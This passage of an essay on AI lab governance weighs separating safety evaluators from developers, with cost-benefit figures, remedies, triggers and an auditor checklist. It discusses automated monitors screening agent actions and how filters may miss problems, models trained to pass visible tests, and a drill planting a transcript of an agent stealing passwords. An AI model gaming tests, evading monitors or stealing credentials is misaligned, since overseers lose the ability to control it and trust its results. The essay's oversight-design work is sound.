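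Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents, not employees, and divided the work by software component rather than separating safety from development. Their experiment is still a reason to doubt that a lab can protect safety by making it everyone's job. A lab could count the safety problems its human developers report before the evaluators find them. If that number drops after a reorganisation while the evaluators find as many problems as before, the developers have probably started leaving safety to someone else.

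### The case for keeping safety and development together

Much safety work consists of changing the model, so safety researchers need to work with the people who train it. OpenAI gave coordination as a reason for putting its safety teams under a research leader in 2026. A broader argument is that alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend, needs access to frontier models and often improves them.

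The sepsis experiment supports the first half of that argument. The two least capable models lost only about 1 and 5 percentage points when they worked in teams, so a researcher who had only those models might have concluded there was little to fix. But in the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. Researchers couldn't have predicted either result from older models. A safety team that gets each new model months after the developers do will study many problems too late to prevent them.

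The second half also has some support. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers, came partly from alignment research and made chatbots much more useful. A model that does what its user meant is both safer and a better product. Developers who understand this have a reason to do some alignment work even if no one requires it.

More capable models aren't reliably safer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares capability and safety scores among models from the same company. On tests of misaligned behaviour, the more capable models tended to be safer at Anthropic and OpenAI, but less safe at Mistral and in the Qwen family. The average correlation across six companies was slightly negative. The comparison covers only four to eight models from each company, and it doesn't test whether alignment work made any of them more capable. Still,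 the results suggest that a lab can't treat its developers' progress on capability as evidence of safety.

Integration can also involve testers before a design becomes expensive to change. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or worked closely with red teaming (attacking an AI system to expose its faults). Eleven said this work started only after the software was built, when fixing a serious fault could be expensive. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later.

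That story supports testing earlier, but it is weak support for putting testers and developers under the same boss, because the hint came from a boss who wanted both the test and the product to succeed. Even the software industry's case for integration makes an exception for dangerous products. The ISTQB syllabus describes a "whole team" approach in which everyone shares a workspace and is responsible for quality, and anyone with the right skills can do any task. It adds that safety-critical work may need highly independent testers, and that most projects do best with several levels of independence at once.

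### When separation pays for itself

A board can compare the costs and benefits with a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that a release has a serious defect. Let *m*₁ be the chance that the lab misses such a defect when evaluators and developers share a leader, and *m*₂ the chance when they don't. *L* is the loss if the lab releases the defect. Separation adds *D* days of delay at a cost of *c* a day, and has a standing cost of *K* per release for extra staff and computing. Separation pays when

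*p*(*m*₁ − *m*₂)*L* > *Dc* + *K*

Suppose 5% of releases have a serious defect, and that evaluators who share a leader with the developers miss 40% of these defects, while separate evaluators miss 25%. Separation then reduces the chance of releasing a defective model from 2% to 1.25%. If such a release would cause a $10 billion loss, that reduction is worth $75 million per release. Seven days of delay at $8 million a day cost $56 million, and the standing cost is $10 million, so separation costs $66 million in total and yields a net gain of only $9 million.

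Small changes in the numbers can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Benefit | Cost | Does separation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75m | $66m | Yes |
| Poorer access means separate evaluators miss 30% | $50m | $66m | No |
| The delay is ten days | $75m | $90m | No |
| The delay is three days | $75m | $34m | Yes |
| Only 3% of releases have a serious defect | $45m | $66m | No |
| The loss would be $20 billion | $150m | $66m | Yes |

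In the original example, reducing the rate at which evaluators miss defects by one percentage point is worth $5 million. An extra day of testing costs $8 million, so it is worthwhile if it reduces that rate by at least 1.6 points. A board can use these figures to compare remedies. If developers' reluctance to share information raises the miss rate from 25% to 30%, fixing that is worth $25 million per release, about as much as saving three days.

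The inputs will be rough. The daily cost of delay should cover only what the new model would have added, since customers can usually keep using the old one. OpenAI's revenue of about $40 billion a year is roughly $110 million a day, so a cost of $8 million a day would mean that the new model added about 7%, before the expense of running it. To gauge the size of the loss, Schuett cites Alphabet, whose shares fell 9%, erasing $100 billion in market value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A loss of $10 billion looks modest by comparison. But Alphabet's loss came from a fairly trivial error and fell on shareholders, so it is a poor guide to the harm that a dangerous model could do to everyone else.

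A lab could estimate the two miss rates by hiding known defects in test versions of a model and counting how many go unnoticed. It would need about 150 defects under each arrangement to have a good chance of distinguishing a 40% miss rate from a 25% one, and few labs will manage that. A dozen defects could still be informative if the lab then investigated why evaluators missed some of them.

### What the rule leaves out

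The most serious omission is irreversible harm. Averages are a reasonable guide to losses that a company can absorb and learn from. The lab in the example could expect to come out $180 million ahead over twenty releases, but a single disaster could bankrupt it long before then, and later profits could not undo deaths or the theft of a model. When the choice is between a week's delay and the risk of a permanent loss, a board shouldn't let a difference of $9 million in either direction decide the matter.

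The lab could instead set a limit on the chance of releasing a serious defect and look for the cheapest arrangement that stays within it. If the limit were 1%, neither arrangement in the example would qualify. To meet it, the separate evaluators could miss at most one defect in five, so the lab would need better tests or a more restricted release as well as a reorganisation.

The rule also treats the number of defects as fixed, although the structure may change how carefully developers work. If they left safety to the evaluators, and the share of defective releases rose from 5% to 8%, separate evaluators who missed a quarter of the defects would miss a serious fault in 2% of all releases. That is the same share as before the split, so the lab would have spent $66 million without making its releases safer. Developers could also become more careful. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies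 expecting an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. If that lowered the share of defective releases to 4%, the benefit would rise to $100 million and the lab would just meet the 1% limit.

The result also depends on whose losses the board counts. If it includes only the 40% of the harm that the company would pay for, the benefit falls to $30 million and separation looks like a bad investment. A calculation for one lab also leaves out its rivals. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies accept the costs of independent audits, those companies may fall behind while the public remains exposed to risks from the others.

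### Remedies and their limits

Guaranteeing evaluators access to models, training records and developers is the most important remedy, because without it the benefits of separation may not outweigh its drawbacks. Evaluators should receive copies of each model automatically, without needing approval for each request. Even then, they can only ask for things they know exist. Wide access to secrets also makes leaks and theft more likely. A lab that limits some evaluators' access for this reason should still give someone on the evaluation side full access.

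Shared tools reduce duplication. If both departments use the same software to run tests and store the results, they can argue about what a score means instead of which score is right. But they could also share the software's faults, and developers could train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on tests they can see, so evaluators should keep some tests private. DORA recommends automated tests and peer review for ordinary changes, with extra scrutiny for risky ones. A lab could treat small updates this way and save its evaluators' time for new models.

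Rotating evaluators through development teams keeps them up to date. An evaluator who spends six months training models will come back knowing the newest techniques and whom to call when a result looks odd. She may also come back with friends whose work she has to judge, or hoping for a permanent job in development. Familiarity with the developers' methods can also narrow her testing. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that colleagues who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults there, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative." Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before auditors examine controls they recently helped to design. A lab could similarly stop evaluators from judging any model they had worked on, and keep a few evaluators who never rotate.

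A liaison officer, an evaluator who attends the developers' meetings and reports back, takes fewer resources than moving whole teams. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a single large project might build artificial general intelligence safely, suggests frequent contact of this kind, such as weekly meetings between the teams for safety, compliance and risk monitoring. It cites an earlier report that called for a clear distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but did not recommend completely separate staff because that might inhibit communication. With a liaison officer, communication between the teams may come to depend on one person. If she is on holiday, or has come to sympathise with the developers, her colleagues may not realise what information they are missing.

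The best evidence for involving evaluators early comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a programme for especially promising drugs called Breakthrough Therapy Designation. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that it shortened clinical development by 23% without affecting how safe the drugs later proved to be. In an earlier version of the paper, they described the programme as speeding up development partly by giving companies more feedback. The FDA remained separate from the companies, so a lab can involve its evaluators early without putting them under the same boss as the developers.

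The programme helped inexperienced companies most, and a frontier lab may gain less because its developers already know roughly what the evaluators will ask. An evaluator who has spent months advising on a safeguard may also be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work, so someone else should run the final test.

Agreed time limits keep a review from dragging on and protect evaluators from an executive who wants to cut a three-week test to five days. But the FDA's experience suggests that deadlines can also make decisions worse. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, in return for meeting time limits on its reviews. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including severe warnings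 and withdrawals from the market. The deadlines may have cut short the final discussions about a drug's risks and how to explain them to doctors and patients.

This can happen without formal deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that these drugs cause more hospitalisations and deaths. Neither study was an experiment, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that faster decisions could do more good than harm. Patients can die waiting for a new drug, which is seldom true of customers waiting for a new model.

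A lab can make time limits on safety evaluations safer by requiring that an unfinished evaluation lead to a restricted release or an extension, never automatic approval. The time limit should start when evaluators receive a working copy of the model without its safeguards. Otherwise, if developers take four days to hand it over, evaluators have four fewer days to test it. The lab should also record how many approvals come on the last permitted day, and recheck those models first.

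## Choosing when to separate and checking that the separation works

A lab can be right to separate evaluation from development and still do it too early. If its evaluators can't yet test a model without the developers' help, giving them a new boss will only isolate them. Congress had a similar worry about splitting Cyber Command from the NSA, so section 1642 delays the split until officials certify that it meets stated conditions. A lab's board could set similar conditions, as long as they are achievable.

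### Conditions to meet first

| Condition | A test the board could apply |
|---|---|
| Able evaluators | Given the lab's previous model, they can match the most dangerous result anyone has since got from it |
| Their own compute | They can run a full set of tests without asking the head of development for machines |
| Guaranteed access | Every new model reaches them automatically, without safeguards, and the developers can't withdraw it |
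| A procedure for disputes | Staff on both sides agree on who decides, by when, and what happens if nobody does |
| A board that can judge evidence | Directors can explain a borderline test result with no executive in the room |

The compute condition has become harder to meet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents' work a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. If the evaluators' budget covers test runs but no agents of their own, they will have to check by hand the work that developers produce with agents.

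A list like this can also become an excuse for never acting. Congress set its conditions for ending the dual hat in 2016, and in 2022 General Nakasone testified that Cyber Command and the NSA were still working to meet them. OODA Loop's *Time to Separate CYBERCOM Or Get Off the Pot* questioned whether anyone felt urgency, and said that if Cyber Command still depended on the NSA after so long, someone probably wanted it to. It argued for either splitting the two organisations or merging them completely.

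Six years of waiting doesn't prove bad faith, since building a military force takes time and Congress made two of the conditions harder to meet in 2020. But an outsider can't tell whether such a delay is in good faith or just convenient.

This problem would be worse at a lab, because the executive who stands to lose authority often controls the hiring and machines that the evaluators need to qualify. At Larkfield, the invented lab, President Varga could refuse each year to let Lindqvist, the head of assurance, hire six evaluators, and then truthfully tell the board that assurance wasn't ready. Some conditions are also hard to meet before a split. For example, directors learn to judge test results by hearing evaluators present them, which won't happen while an executive summarises everything first.

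The board can guard against this by setting a date, perhaps nine months away, on which the split happens unless the directors vote to postpone it. A vote to postpone should name the unmet condition, the person responsible for meeting it and a new date, and the board should allow only one postponement. Someone other than the affected executives should apply the tests, and nobody should add conditions later.

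### Events that justify moving sooner

IFP, an American think tank, proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and at what level companies should have a reason to move resources elsewhere. A board could use the same "if-then" approach to set which events would trigger separation. It should choose these events while things are calm, because executives under pressure will find reasons why a particular event doesn't count.

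Separation is most urgent when a model is close to a dangerous capability threshold, because the next test result may be the one the lab least wants. That is also a very bad time to give the evaluators a new manager. The board should keep the team as it is but receive its results directly, and should bar anyone from dismissing or reassigning an evaluator until the tests are over.

A share listing gives more notice. Before the listing, a few owners can usually write protections for the safety side into the company's charter, but afterwards such a change may need the votes of investors who paid a price based on expected fast growth. Executives who own shares would also lose the most money from a bad test result in the months before a listing.

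A single overridden warning is weak evidence of a problem, because the safety side is sometimes wrong. The board might act once executives have rejected or cut short three of the last five requests for more testing. The count has to include the requests they cut short, because a list of formal overrides would leave out cases like Lindqvist's test, which Varga cut short.

In any of these cases the board can order access and machine time within a day, but skilled evaluators and well-informed directors take months to find. Outside evaluators can fill some of the gap.

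### When AI does much of the research

Automation is harder to notice than a listing because it has no date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Anthropic also admitted that human review of the code had become a bottleneck, which is more worrying for a board.

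In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. About 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any time.

People can't watch 30,000 agents, so software does most of the monitoring. One system screens each action in advance, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another reads finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. An auditor would have to read a random sample of the other 99,950 to find out whether the filter works well or misses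 most of what matters. Whoever adjusts the filter largely decides what the human reviewers learn, so evaluators should do this rather than the developers whose agents are being monitored.

Claude also produced the 26% figure. One copy studied how staff carried out different kinds of task, and another rated how automated each kind was. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures, which should make them easier to trust.

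By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own. Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. An agent's day may be worth much less than a person's, but the quality of agents' work is improving. In October, agents working without help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

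METR tried to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which none of this measures directly. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a measure combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that on a naive extrapolation, AI that fully builds its own successors was less than a year away, though he accepted that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could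 hit a bottleneck.

Even without that extrapolation, waiting has become riskier. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a lab that takes 18 months to meet its conditions will make almost three years' worth of progress at the old pace. Evaluators who were good enough when the board wrote the list may no longer be good enough by then.

AI could also speed up the checking. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Still, evaluators with good agents may be able to run tests as fast as developers build models. Directors would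 still need as much time as before to read the results and decide what they mean.

Restricting one dangerous model won't necessarily give evaluators time to catch up, because developers may shift computing power to other models that also need checking. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

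A board shouldn't base this trigger on how productive staff feel. In a March 2026 poll of Anthropic's research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thought this was somewhat high, and that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that speeding up the researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. The same poll could therefore mean that the company was close to doubling its progress or far from it. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions. Published build and review times are a firmer basis, and the board could act as soon as the lab starts training one model before the evaluators have finished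 evaluating the previous one.

### The order of the change

Before changing anything, the lab should write down how it made its last five or so release decisions, including what the evaluators asked for and what they got. After a reorganisation, people on both sides will have reasons to remember the old arrangement as better or worse than it was.

The evaluators' reporting line should move next. Their new boss has to be in place before the budget is final, because the head of development is the wrong person to argue for their share of the machines. The evaluators' budget and written rights of access should follow within days. Until they have both, they have lost their place at the developers' meetings and gained nothing in return, and a busy developer could ignore their requests without meaning any harm.

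Leaders should hand over the right to decide on releases only when the person receiving it is already getting good evidence. If a head of safety gets a veto before her team can test a model properly, she must either approve releases blindly or refuse them without good reasons, and people will soon stop taking the veto seriously. It also helps to make the change between releases, so that nobody takes it as a verdict on a particular model.

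The lab should then try a false alarm. An outsider could plant a transcript in which an agent appears to steal passwords, then time how long the news takes to reach someone who can halt the model. The drill could take place on a Friday evening while the chief executive is on a flight. If only fifty transcripts a week reach a person, this one may never arrive, and the lab should know that. In a harder version, the developers insist that nothing is wrong. Few people should know about the drill in advance, but one of them must be able to call it off before it disrupts customers.

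After a year, the directors should compare the new decisions with the old ones and choose whether to keep, strengthen or undo the arrangement. They will probably have only a few major releases to compare, so averages won't mean much and they will need to read the disputed cases in full. They should also do a quick review after the first release, because a year is now a long time to leave a mistake uncorrected.

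### A checklist for the auditor

An accurate figure can still mislead. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw the private version and calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed twofold. An auditor should therefore choose which releases to examine and ask for the records behind each number.

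1. **When did the evaluators get the final model?** Two days before launch is a bad answer, and so is a date that nobody recorded. A lab can improve the figure by counting from an early snapshot, or by handing over a copy that still refuses dangerous requests. The auditor should check that the evaluators tested the same model that customers received, along with a version without safeguards, and count only the days when they had machines to run the tests.

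2. **How many decisions changed after a challenge?** If none did in a year of difficult releases, the challenges probably don't matter. A lab can raise the number by moving a launch from Tuesday to Thursday, or by proposing something reckless that it always meant to soften. It helps to ask what each change cost the developers. A falling number may be good news if they have started consulting the evaluators earlier.

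3. **How often did executives override safety advice, and what reason did they write down?** Be suspicious of reasons that someone wrote after the launch, or that use the same wording every time. A record with no overrides can be just as bad, because safety staff may have learned to recommend only what executives will accept. Early drafts of their advice would reveal this, as would requests for time or machines that executives cut.

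4. **Who sets the safety head's pay?** The worst answer is the head of development, especially if there is a bonus for launching on time. A lab can have its board formally approve the pay while the chief executive chooses the amount, or offer a fixed salary alongside shares worth many times more. The auditor should find out who proposed the figure and how much the safety head would lose if a launch slipped by six months.

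5. **How many safety leaders left?** Several departures in a year are a warning, particularly if they came soon after disputes. A lab can keep the number low by moving critics to other jobs, since someone with a new title hasn't left, or by making it very expensive to resign. The auditor should speak privately to the people who moved as well as those who went. She should also compare the number with departures elsewhere in the company, in case the safety leaders left as part of a wider turnover.
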